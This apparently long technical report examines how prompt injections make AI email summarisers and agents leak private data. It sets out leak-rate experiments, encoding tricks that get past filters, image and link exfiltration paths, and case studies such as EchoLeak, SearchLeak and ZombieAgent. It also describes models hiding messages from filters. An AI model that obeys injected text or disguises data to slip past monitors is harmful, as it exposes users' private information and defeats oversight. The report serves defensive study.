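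The firm can also add invented entries, called honeytokens, to the address book and watch for them in the output. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) gives the chance of detecting an injection that takes one address at random as k/(m + k) × (1 − β), where the model can see m real addresses and k honeytokens. β is the chance that the filter misses a leaked honeytoken. With 40 real addresses, 10 honeytokens and a filter that never misses, the chance of detection is 20%. An injection that copies the whole address book will always include a honeytoken, but the filter is more likely to miss it if the addresses are encoded.

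### Who may see which address

A filter can't decide every case from a list of strings alone, because Dana may see Lee's private address but the supplier may not. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) treats privacy as whether a flow of information suits its context, which includes the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. For example, a postal address belongs in a delivery order but not in a request for product support.

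The firm could therefore store each value v with the set A(v) of people who may see it. If R is the set of people who will receive a response, the filter blocks the response when it contains v and R includes anyone outside A(v). R includes the supplier for a draft reply, and whoever runs the server for an image URL. For Lee's address, A(v) could start with the recipients of the older message that contained it, since they have already seen the address.

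This rule stops the leak through an image, but it lets the "Related contacts" line onto Dana's screen, because Dana is in A(v). To remove the line, the filter must also check whether the task needs the address. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), which audits the privacy of AI agents, tests these separately. Its contextual test checks whether the recipient has a legitimate reason to receive this fact about this person. Its data minimisation test removes even a harmless item if the task doesn't need it. A third test flags any identifying detail about someone other than the user, so it would flag Lee's address even if Dana had asked for it.

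*AgentPrivArena* counts an email domain or job title as relevant, but not as sufficient permission. By that standard, defining A(v) as "anyone with a company email address" is too broad. Someone in the sales team, for example, has no obvious need for Lee's home address. Deciding automatically who needs a value requires a judgement about the task, and a model that makes that judgement can be fooled, as can the judge models that check summaries.

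### One secret, six models and a page to summarise

Rahman and Kim tested exact matching as part of an experiment that used a dummy session token as the secret. The agent's instructions allowed it to send the token only to one trusted host, and it never needed to send the token to summarise the page. The attacker controlled only the page and did not know the token.

Each agent read its instructions, the request, the token and the page, then made a single decision, either to post data to a web address or to finish with a reply. The tools only recorded what the agent tried to do. Rahman and Kim counted a leak if the token appeared in the reply or in a post to any other host. They compared each poisoned page with a clean one.

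They began with ten kinds of plainly worded attack, then reworded one that steered the agent's choice of tool in seven new ways. Some versions presented the token as a routine required field, and others gave the attacker's host a name resembling the trusted host's. The last column below covers these seven versions and the plain original.

| Model | Success of ten plain attacks | Success of the reworded set |
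|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

All six models are old, and the exact percentages are unstable. GPT-4o leaked the token in all 20 trials of two versions and in none of the trials of two others, so the 40% depends heavily on which wordings Rahman and Kim wrote. One version that always worked on GPT-4o never worked on GPT-4o-mini. The run described earlier used an identical set-up and gave 31.9%.

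Adapting a successful attack worked better than writing a new one. Thirteen new pages produced no leaks from GPT-4o in 130 trials. Rahman and Kim then kept a successful page and changed only the field's name and its short justification. The attack worked in 10 of 40 trials when the name described an arbitrary identifier, but in none of 20 when it suggested a credential. The word "key" or "token" apparently made the model more careful. An email address has no such label, so that caution may not protect Lee's address, though the experiment didn't include contact details.

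Several defences that depend on a model had mixed results:

- A longer confidentiality instruction, which listed forbidden uses and ended with a ban on sending the token "in any form", reduced GPT-4o's leaks to 0 in 120 trials. Without those three words, the rate was 48.8%.
- A separate GPT-4o-mini detector flagged all 80 poisoned pages it saw and no clean ones, but its prompt described this very kind of attack.
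- SecAlign, a published method of training models to resist injections, left a Llama agent leaking in 32.5% of trials. The rate was 21.2% with no defence and 38.8% when the page arrived in a separate input channel. These differences are small enough to be chance.

Rahman and Kim reduced leaks to zero on the same Llama agent by using one model to read the page and another to hold the token. A destination allow-list, which permits requests only to approved hosts, also reduced leaks to zero. The ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 trials, but its true leak rate could still be as high as 7.4%, and it's unclear from the test which part of the product prevented leaks.

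### Encoded secrets

Rahman and Kim then tested what happens when the page contains instructions to disguise the token. They ran 20 trials on GPT-4o with each encoding and compared three conditions: no filter, a filter that searched for the token as written, and an improved filter that first removed separators and undid reversal, hex and base64. The second column shows how each encoding would change Lee's address.

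| Encoding | Lee's address | No filter | Plain matching | Decoding first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | `lee.home@example.com` | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | `moc.elpmaxe@emoh.eel` | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hex | `6c65652e686f…` | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | `bGVlLmhvbWVA…` | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hyphens added | `l-e-e-.-h-o-m-e…` | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Spaces added | `l e e . h o m e…` | 25% | 25% | 0% |
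| **Average of the six** | | **56.7%** | **50.0%** | **0%** |
| ROT13 | `yrr.ubzr@rknzcyr.pbz` | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Caesar shift of 3 | `ohh.krph@hadpsoh.frp` | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base32 | `NRSWKLTI…` | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average of the three** | | **33.3%** | **33.3%** | **33.3%** |

Plain matching stopped only the unencoded token. The improved filter stopped all six forms it was built for but had no rule for the last three. One of these is ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet.

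The 33.3% is the average of one encoding that got past the filter every time and two that never produced a leak, even with no filter. To find out why those two failed, Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o directly to encode the token. It got Caesar right every time and base32 wrong every time. So the Caesar attack failed because the model didn't follow that page's instructions, and a better page might have worked. The base32 attack might work on a model that can write base32.

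To catch encoded private values, a filter can either find and decode encoded passages in the response before matching, or encode every private value in advance and search for the results. The second method avoids having to find where an encoded passage begins, but base64 complicates it by converting three bytes at a time. Lee's address therefore has three possible encodings, depending on how many characters come before it.

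The number of forms also grows quickly when an attacker combines encodings. With six methods applied up to three deep, the filter would need to search for as many as 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 forms of each address. An attacker who invents a new substitution alphabet has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, to choose from. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) notes that a scanner looking for known sensitive data will also pass a text that encodes a key in its spacing rather than its letters.

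Email addresses are somewhat easier to protect than tokens because they have a recognisable shape. The reversed, ROT13 and Caesar versions of Lee's address still look like email addresses, so an ordinary email pattern would find them, and the source check would remove them because they don't appear in any of the emails. Hex and base64 hide that shape, so an attacker facing both filters would use another encoding that hides it but isn't on the decoding list.

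Attackers find these disguises without special training. In *Gandalf*, an online game, players try to make a model reveal a password. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) shows a player getting past a substring check by asking for the password in reverse. A level that added a model as a checker and a stricter prompt was much harder. In the game's summarising version, only 6.3% of the players who reached that level beat it, although all of them had beaten each defence separately.

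The game used OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier, and its players could try again after seeing each response. An attacker who emails Dana usually can't see the summary, which makes it harder to learn from a failure. Pfister and colleagues found that ending a session after three blocked attempts would stop 75% of the attacks that had got past all the separate defences. A mail program could stop summarising messages from a sender after several matches, but if someone else was using a supplier's account, Dana would also lose summaries of the supplier's own messages.

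### Which zeros are measurements

Some of the 0% leak rates in Rahman and Kim's results follow from how they defined a leak. Their plain filter blocked any post that contained the token and went to an untrusted host, and it removed the token from replies. They used the same conditions to count leaks, so the leak rate for unencoded attacks had to be 0%. Their 720 trials still confirmed that the models tried to leak the token and that the filter intercepted it.

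The 0% results for the allow-list and the divided agent also follow from their designs. The allow-list ignores the content of a request, so encoding can't affect it, and a model that never receives the token can't disclose it. The 0% after decoding was nearly guaranteed too, because Rahman and Kim chose the encodings and wrote the decoder for them. By contrast, GPT-4o's 0% on the ten plain attacks does measure the model's behavior, because it could have leaked the token.

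They also point out that the filter's lack of false alarms means little. The token was a distinctive string with no proper use in the task, so any appearance was a leak. Lee's address sometimes belongs in the answer, so a fair test would include ordinary emails and requests that call for a protected address and count how often the filter removed it anyway.

Chauhan and Revankar included harmless requests when they tested text matching on prompts that tried to extract credentials. Substring matching had a false positive rate of 8% and an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so guessing would give 0.5. Approximate matching raised the AUROC to 0.80 and the false positive rate to 11%, so tolerating small changes in the text caught more leaks but also flagged more harmless requests.

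Rahman and Kim's test is also limited because it covers only one decision. A real agent may try another route after the filter refuses its first action, or split the token across several requests, none of which contains the whole string. Rahman and Kim did not test either possibility.

Chauhan and Revankar's small test of slow leaks suggests that splitting a secret across responses would get it past this kind of filter. They wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, in which the model gave away a little of a secret in four to eight of the turns. Checking each response for the secret caught none of the 50 leaks. A monitor that kept a running total of how much it estimated the model had revealed caught 90% of them without blocking any harmless conversations. It missed some short leaks, which ended before the total reached its threshold. They call these results preliminary. A summariser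 that starts afresh with every email would have to keep a running total across emails to catch leaks this way.

### Why no test of the text alone can catch every leak

A longer list of encodings would have caught ROT13, but no list can be complete. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, prove a general version of this. They describe a filter as a function f and the permitted outputs as a set P:

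f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise f(x) = x′, where x′ is a permitted replacement such as a refusal.

In their proof, Glukhov and colleagues assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation g that someone describes to it and write g(x) instead of x. They also assume that the recipient may know how to reverse g when the filter does not. They require the filter to judge meaning consistently, so if x is forbidden, g(x) is also forbidden for anyone who can turn it back into x.

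Suppose the filter allows "Forty chairs will arrive a week late" and blocks a sentence containing Lee's address. Some reversible g turns the blocked sentence into the one about chairs. The recipient might know how to reverse g, so the filter has to block the sentence about chairs too. The same reasoning applies to any other allowed sentence. P must therefore contain either nothing or every possible output, so the filter blocks everything or nothing.

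In a narrow sense, the theorem doesn't apply to an exact-match filter, because the filter doesn't try to judge meaning. It can remove every listed string, but g(x) isn't on the list, so the recipient still gets the address.

How well the assumptions hold for Dana's summariser depends on the model and on where its output goes. GPT-4o could apply several simple encodings but not base32, so it only partly satisfies the first assumption. Glukhov and colleagues expect models with code tools to come closer. They also note that an attacker usually doesn't know which outputs the filter permits, and so would use a general-purpose transformation. The result often looks like gibberish, which a filter could reject as out of place in a summary. Turning an unknown address into a natural sentence about chairs would take a more elaborate code.

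An attacker who writes the hidden paragraph chooses the transformation, so they know how to reverse it. But they must also receive the output. If the summary stays on Dana's screen as plain text, only Dana sees it, and it looks like nonsense. The theorem matters when the text is sent out in an image address, a tool call or a reply.

The proof covers filters that read only the output. A filter that also reads the supplier's email might find the instruction that describes g. Glukhov and colleagues point to a different obstacle for such filters, Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves in a forbidden way. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. Many hidden instructions are also far simpler than an arbitrary program, so a test could still be useful even if it couldn't judge every possible instruction.

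Glukhov and colleagues also show that two permitted outputs are enough to leak a secret. The attacker assigns 0 to one output and 1 to the other, then has the model reveal a different bit of the secret in each separate request. Lee's 20-character address would take 100 requests with the five-bit code used earlier for covert channels.

As a partial remedy, Glukhov and colleagues suggest restricting email summaries to fixed templates, and they list ten examples. One states that a named sender has assigned a task with a deadline. A choice among ten templates can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a date chosen from one year can carry another 8.5. At 11.8 bits per summary, leaking Lee's address would take at least nine summaries, and the attacker would have to see them all. A free-text field would remove most of this protection, so Glukhov and colleagues suggest that ordinary software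 could fill some of the fields. Dana's summaries would be safer but would often leave out what she wanted to know.

### A model that hides messages in its choice of words

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a second impossibility result, under stronger assumptions, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. For any ordinary model whose outputs vary enough, someone could build a malicious counterpart whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the ordinary model's, even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

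A language model normally uses random numbers to pick its words. In this construction, a malicious model replaces those numbers with an encrypted message. Because the encrypted message looks random, the text reads like the ordinary model's output, but the message can be recovered from the model's choice of words. The encryption relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. One such puzzle requires the solver to square a number t times in succession, modulo the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

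The theorem also measures harm with a function that neither the model nor the filter can access while the model is running. This suits cases where the harm appears only later, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

Dana's summariser meets few of these conditions. An injection can influence what the model writes, but it can't replace the random numbers the application uses to choose tokens. At temperature 0 there are no random choices to hide a message in, and even at higher temperatures a three-sentence summary has limited room for one. Ball and colleagues also say that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful output is easy to recognise, as Lee's address is in plain text.

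They prove a related result for filters on the input, again assuming a model built to look for hidden puzzles. For some such models, a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones, because only the model has time to solve the puzzle. These proofs would concern Dana's firm mainly if it didn't trust the company that provided the model. An outsider with access only to the supplier's mailbox could more easily use ROT13.

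## Controls on what is displayed and which addresses can be contacted

A ROT13 copy of Lee's address inside an image URL does no harm if Dana's browser never requests the image. Some controls therefore restrict the network requests a response can cause, regardless of its content. A new encoding doesn't bypass these controls, which is why a destination allow-list stopped every leak in Rahman and Kim's experiment.

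### From the model's text to Dana's screen

The model writes Markdown text. A parser turns this text into a tree of elements, such as paragraphs, links and images, and a renderer turns the tree into HTML. The best time to remove a link or image is between these two steps, when each one is a separate element with a known address.

A filter that searches the raw text has to cover every way of writing a link. Usually the address comes straight after the link's text, but a reference-style link has a short label there and the address on another line. 0DIN describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's program for writing software with AI, in which the attacker used an injection to request the same image in five formats. Sanitisers and renderers treat the formats differently, and the attacker needed only one format to work.

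A sanitiser deletes elements that could make the browser contact another server. Markdown can contain raw HTML, so these include scripts, frames and styles that load a background picture, as well as ordinary images. Allowing only a short list of harmless elements, such as paragraphs, lists and bold type, is safer than deleting a list of dangerous ones, because the sanitiser then removes any element the developer forgot to list instead of leaving it active.

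Links need a separate decision because they send nothing until Dana clicks them. The application can delete the address, show it as plain text that she can't click, or ask her before opening it. Plain text prevents a careless click, but she can still copy the address into her browser.

The browser then applies the page's Content Security Policy, which the application's server sends with the page. The entry `img-src 'self'` permits images only from the server that supplied the page, while `*.bing.com` permits them from every subdomain of bing.com. If the sanitiser misses an image, the browser still blocks it if its host is not listed. But `img-src` does not restrict links, and the policy protects only the page it comes with.

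Developers can easily leave part of a product unprotected. In 2023, researcher Johann Rehberger reported data leaks through images to Microsoft and OpenAI. According to his Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft added a content security policy (CSP) to Bing Chat that May. OpenAI added a check of image addresses in December, but its Mac and iPhone apps lacked it.

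An application can still display outside images by using an image proxy, a server that fetches pictures for the browser. Chi (2026), in *Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags*, recommends a proxy that contacts only listed hosts, removes everything after the question mark in an address, and returns the picture itself to the browser. The list provides most of the protection, because an attacker can also put data in the host name or path, which the proxy does not remove. A proxy that fetched any address would send that data from the firm's server instead of Dana's browser.

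These controls do not cover the assistant's tools, which send requests from the program that runs them. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an injection that made Gemini open an address containing the user's saved information and location. Gemini's restrictions on images and Markdown did not apply to its browsing tool. Google has since blocked this attack, but tools still need their own allow-list of destinations, which the program should check before sending each request.

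| Control | What it guarantees when it works | What it costs Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Show the response as plain text | Displaying it causes no requests | No headings, bold type or working links |
| Remove outside images and active HTML | The browser loads nothing automatically from another server | No charts, logos or pictures from the web |
| Delete or disable links | No click in the summary sends data | She has to find the link in the original email |
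| CSP | The browser loads resources only from listed hosts | Pictures from other hosts are missing |
| Image proxy with a list of hosts | Her browser contacts only the proxy, which contacts only listed hosts | Some pictures are missing or load more slowly |
| Destination allow-list for tools | Tools contact only listed hosts | The assistant can't open most of the web |

These guarantees concern the first host that receives the request. They don't cover what that host does next.

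### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI document

According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*, a Markdown sanitiser blocks external images in Gemini. Google instead checks links with Safe Browsing, and Tenable observed that Gemini also redirected them through a google.com address, presumably so that Google could check the destination when the user clicked.

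In July 2025, Microsoft said it had blocked leaks through Markdown images and then taken similar steps against "certain untrusted links", but it did not explain which links qualify. It also said it looks for variants of each reported flaw instead of fixing only the one reported. Later flaws in Copilot show that finding variants is hard.

OpenAI has published the most detail on these controls. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why OpenAI didn't rely on a list of reputable sites. Many such sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

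OpenAI instead checks the whole address. It runs a crawler that records public web pages and has no access to users' conversations. If an address is already in the crawler's index, ChatGPT can load it automatically. If it isn't, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. An address that existed before Dana's conversation is very unlikely to contain her colleagues' details, even in encoded form. The crawler's independence matters because if the index added addresses that ChatGPT users opened, one person's leaked data could become part of a "known" address.

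Useful links can also trigger the check if they are new. OpenAI gives the example of a link to a car search that also tells the search site that the user lives in London. The user may want that search, so ChatGPT asks for approval instead of blocking the link. ChatGPT also asks for confirmation on every link to websites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them.

A related mechanism, Safe Url, tries to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. OpenAI says that Safe Url then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. It applies to page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for longer investigations.

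### EchoLeak and a link format the filter missed

EchoLeak began with an email from outside the firm to someone who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its instructions and put private data into a web address. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the data got past two controls on the output.

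Copilot removed external links from its responses, but its filter did not recognise links or images written in Markdown's reference style. An injection could therefore place an image in the response that the browser would try to load without a click. Such gaps are predictable when a filter recognises less Markdown than the renderer. If Copilot had deleted images from the parsed tree, one rule would have been enough, because inline and reference-style images produce the same element once parsed.

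The browser's CSP still blocked images from the attacker's own server, so the researchers searched the hosts that the policy permitted. They found a SharePoint service that fetched content from any address it received, but this worked only if the user had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found a Teams preview service that did the same without an invitation. Dana's browser would have contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams would have contacted the attacker.

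*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, dates the public advisory to 11 June 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known exploitation against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records severity scores for the flaw of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both entries classify the attack as requiring no action by the user.

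The policy that Ravia reproduced also permitted images from `*.bing.com`.

### SearchLeak and an image that loaded too early

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) describes a leak from Copilot's enterprise search that used that entry. The attack started with a link instead of an email. The link pointed to a genuine Microsoft address and contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. When the user clicked, Copilot searched the user's mail and wrote an HTML image tag whose address contained the subject line of a message. In the demonstration, the subject line included a security code.

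Microsoft had a control for dangerous HTML. It wrapped Copilot's response in a code block, which makes the browser display markup as text. But Copilot streamed its response, so the words appeared on the screen as the model wrote them, and the steps happened in the wrong order:

1. Copilot sent the first part of the response, including the image tag.
2. The browser added the tag to the page and requested the image.
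3. Copilot finished writing.
4. The application wrapped the whole response in a code block.

The finished page was harmless, but the request had already been sent, so anyone who checked only the page would have concluded that the control worked.

The browser's request went to Bing, so the CSP allowed it. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given address, and its server fetched that address to analyse the picture. The address pointed to the attacker's server, so the attacker could read the subject line in that server's log. The CSP did not block Bing's request because a CSP governs only what the browser loads.

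Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers too, so customers had nothing to install. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its numerical score was a medium 6.5 because the user had to click once. Microsoft found no evidence of malicious use. Varonis doesn't say which of the weaknesses the patch removed.

Varonis recommends sanitising the output as the application renders it, not afterwards. The simpler of two ways to do this is to hold the response until the model has finished, sanitise all of it and then show it. Users would notice the delay in a long answer, but it would matter little to Dana, whose summary is only three sentences long.

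The other way is to keep streaming, with the application passing each new piece of text through the parser and adding an element to the page only after the sanitiser has approved it. If a link or image is incomplete, the application waits for the rest, since half an address might look harmless. This is harder to get right, and it suits only controls that can check one element at a time. A source check that might block the whole summary must run on all of it before any is displayed. Otherwise Dana could read the attacker's phone number in case A, and perhaps write it down, before the filter removed it.

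### Superhuman and a host that stores what it receives

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had a CSP that blocked images from unknown hosts but permitted docs.google.com. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains that this was enough for a leak because anyone can create a Google Form on that host and write a link that fills in and submits an answer. A request for such a link looks just like a request for an image.

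In the demonstration, a user asked for a summary of recent mail. One unopened message contained an injection that made the assistant write a Markdown image whose URL was the form's address, with the contents of other emails filled in as the form's answer. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form. PromptArmor extracted the full text of several sensitive emails in one response and parts of more than 40 emails in another. Google's server never had to contact the attacker, who only had to open the form and read the answers.

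PromptArmor reported the flaw on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and released a first patch the next day. It kept releasing patches until 11 January 2026, partly because its other products had related problems. Superhuman Go, an assistant that works across a user's accounts, displayed images from the attacker's host, so the attack there didn't need Google Forms. Superhuman Mail's web search could also open any address, which let an attacker extract data without an image.

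The same form trick worked a few months later on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after OpenAI extended it to everyday tasks such as sorting email. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* reports that OpenAI received the details on 21 April 2026 and has since fixed the flaw. By then OpenAI had described its check against an index of public addresses. A form address containing somebody's private email would not be in that index, so the check either didn't cover images in Codex or failed there. When OpenAI published the method, Embrace The Red warned that this could happen because a company's developers may not all know about a control or use it.

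Allow-lists for tools have also included hosts that attackers can use to collect stolen data. Willison describes an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. Cowork could send requests only to a short list of hosts, but the list included Anthropic's API, which accepts files from any customer. The injection supplied the attacker's API key, and Cowork uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. Antigravity's default list included webhook.site, a service designed to record the requests it receives.

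A host's name is a poor guide to whether it belongs on the list. A developer has to check whether an outsider can make the host fetch another address, as was possible with Teams and Bing, or store text where the outsider can read it, as with Google Forms. The host's ownership can also change, as with the lapsed domain in ForcedLeak. A large company's host often does worse on these checks than a small company's, because it runs many services under one name.

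Narrower rules help when the application needs a host and can't block it. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, which describes an earlier version of the attack on Anthropic's interface, suggests letting Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The host would stay on the allowlist, but the attacker's key would no longer work. For a summariser, the easiest option is to allow images only from the application's own server.

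### Spelling out data with permitted links

A stricter rule lets the assistant open only addresses that it didn't write. The assistant then can't put private data into an address, but it can still leak data through its choice of which address to open. A choice among k equally likely links carries log₂ k bits, so one choice among 26 links carries about 4.7 bits, enough to identify one letter. Three such choices can distinguish 26³, or 17,576, possibilities.

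With the five-bit code used earlier, Lee's 20-character address contains 100 bits. The number of choices the attacker needs depends on how many links the assistant can choose from each time:

| Links available for each choice | Bits per choice | Choices needed for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 50 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 22 |
| 36 (letters and digits) | 5.2 | 20 |
| 1,024 | 10.0 | 10 |

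Ayush Paul's alphabet of links worked this way. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) explains that the rules for Claude's `web_fetch` tool reliably blocked the obvious attack, in which the model adds private data to the end of an attacker's address, but still let the model choose among links on a page it had already opened. Paul's site showed the links only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to spot.

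The permission to follow such links was already public. Ten months earlier, Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, had quoted Anthropic's documentation for the developer version of the tool, which listed addresses from previously fetched pages as permitted and warned of a remaining risk. The rule worked as Anthropic had written it, so testing whether the software enforced it would not have exposed the problem.

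dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, points out that the tool could only read pages and had no ability to submit anything. Reading was enough, because the path of each request told Paul's server which letter Claude had chosen. Anthropic's fix, which ended link-following on fetched pages, costs users some convenience, since Claude can no longer click through a site to find the page they need. Developers who use the tool through Anthropic's programming interface can also limit it to a list of domains.

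ChatGPT had a similar weakness. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as given. Radware's researchers put a prepared address for each letter and digit in an email, and ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the data. The researchers also made a separate address for each character in each position, so that they could recover the order if requests arrived out of sequence. Ten positions require 260 addresses for letters and 100 for digits. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the CSP in the user's browser did not apply. Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

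OpenAI's index requires the prepared addresses to be public already, which makes such an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Embrace The Red observes that a larger website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and that OpenAI's paper acknowledges this method. OpenAI promises only to prevent leaks through the address itself, and in this attack no single address contains private data.

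Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same URL twice in one session, or caching each page for a few minutes so that a second visit sends no request. Either measure would disrupt the simplest version of the attack on Lee's email address, which contains the letter e five times. The attacker could respond by creating a separate page for each character at each position. With 26 letters, the dot and the @ sign, 20 positions would need 560 indexed pages. That would hinder an attacker in a hurry, but not one who already runs a large website.

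An agent's choice of references can also reveal information without an instruction to spell anything. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built web pages that offered an agent several references on different subjects. The agent opened the one most relevant to its user's question, so the researchers could infer something about the question and then offer a narrower set. For a question about why flu can be more severe than COVID-19 in children, the first choice might separate clinical outcomes from biological mechanisms, and the second might separate the immune response from how the disease develops.

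When the agent had four references to choose from, it made an observable request in 98.7% of trials, and the researchers inferred the right subject in 93.8% of those. Inferring the agent's state from the number, order and timing of its requests was less reliable. On 500 questions from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the full method recovered the concepts in a question with an average F1 score of 0.89, using about 6.5 probes per question. Four published defences against injection changed the scores by less than 0.03. This is unsurprising, since the agent sent no private text and did nothing its user would have objected to.

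Liang and colleagues propose a defence in which the agent fetches a fixed number of pages without regard to the private information, then chooses among the copies saved on its own computer. The website receives the same kind of request whatever the user asked. This reduced the F1 score from 0.89 to 0.39 without extra model calls, but the requests still revealed something. The experiment shows that limiting a tool to existing links doesn't make its requests independent of private data. It gives little indication of how often an attacker would recover Lee's address without errors, because exact spelling matters more than subject there.

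### Dana's summary behind these controls

Suppose Dana's summariser waits for the full response, parses it with the same parser as the renderer, and keeps only text formatting and links whose whole address appears in the visible email. The CSP permits images only from the application's own server, and the summariser has no tools.

In case B, the injection makes the model write an image whose address contains the private email addresses of Dana's colleagues, in any encoding the attacker chooses. The parser identifies the image and the sanitiser deletes it. If a bug lets the image through, the browser doesn't send the request because the attacker's host is not on the list. To get past both controls, an attacker would need a bug in the sanitiser and a way to make the firm's own server forward or store the data.

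Permitted links can still leak a small amount of data. If the visible email contains 26 links, an injection can make the model show the one that corresponds to the first letter of Lee's address. If Dana clicks it, the attacker learns that letter, which is 4.7 bits of information. Learning the rest would take many more emails and clicks, so removing all links is probably worth the inconvenience only for people with unusually sensitive mail.

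These controls also do not remove the "Related contacts" line if the model writes it as ordinary text. That requires an exact-match filter or a source check.

These controls do nothing in case A. "Support contact: 202-555-0199" contains no image, link or HTML, so the parser treats it as an ordinary paragraph and the sanitiser keeps it. The browser loads nothing to display it, so the CSP has nothing to block. Deleting links would have defeated the false Copilot notice in Permiso's test, which needed the reader to click, but an attacker who expects this can give a phone number instead. Some phones automatically make phone numbers tappable. The application can switch this off, but Dana can still dial the number on her desk phone.

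## Output filters compared with input-side controls

In case A, display controls leave the attacker's phone number on Dana's screen, whereas an input-side control tries to stop the model from writing it. Two studies from 2026 give opposite impressions of which side works better. In one, only an output filter withstood the attacks, while in the other, an input-side detector caught attacks that an output filter missed.

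### Removing text that Dana can't see

Before building the prompt, the application can delete any text that Dana's mail program would not show her, including HTML comments, zero-size text and zero-width characters. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Barracuda recommends this along with checks on the output.

In cases A and B, the attacker's paragraph then never reaches the model. The same step would have stopped Gibney's attack. It also prevents hidden text from causing omissions, which an output filter can't repair.

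This control is deterministic, but it works only if the application and the mail program treat the same text as visible. The source check depends on the same distinction, so mistaking a hidden paragraph for visible text would defeat both controls.

*Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an attack that used a fake email thread instead of hidden text. Dana could read such a thread and become suspicious, but people ask for summaries so that they don't have to read long threads.

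### Marking, detecting and cleaning the rest

Microsoft developed Spotlighting to help a model distinguish untrusted text from the user's request. The developer's instructions tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text, and the application marks it in one of three ways:

- Delimiting puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the email.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words.
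- Encoding converts the whole email to a form such as base64, which the model decodes as it reads.

Random delimiters are harder for an attacker to forge, and datamarking marks the injected text along with the rest of the document. But delimiting, datamarking and encoding all depend on the model following the warning about untrusted text, so none of them is guaranteed to work. Encoding also requires a model that can decode long passages accurately, or the summary will be worse.

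A classifier can instead look for injections before the summariser reads the email. Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages. When it flags a text, the application must block the prompt or respond in some other way. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models over 41,824 attack runs, found that classifiers built to detect harmful chat messages performed poorly on injected content. It also found that security instructions in the prompt were the most effective single defence it tested, although their effect on ordinary work varied between models.

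When a classifier blocks a clean email by mistake, the user loses the whole summary. In the hypothetical email service with 100,000 summaries and 20 attacks a day, a classifier that wrongly flagged one clean email in 1,000 would do this to about 100 users a day. With the same error rate, the source check would remove 30 genuine details a day and leave the rest of each summary in place.

DataFilter rewrites the email instead of blocking it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a small language model that reads the user's request and the untrusted text, then outputs the text without the injection. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained the model on about 19,000 ordinary examples, adding an instruction from one example to the data of another and using the original data as the correct output. They also included clean examples so that the model would learn to copy harmless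 text unchanged.

Across several benchmarks with fixed attacks, DataFilter reduced the average attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, and ordinary performance fell by about one percentage point. It added a little over half a second and less than $0.0005 per task. At that price, 100,000 summaries would cost at most about $50 more.

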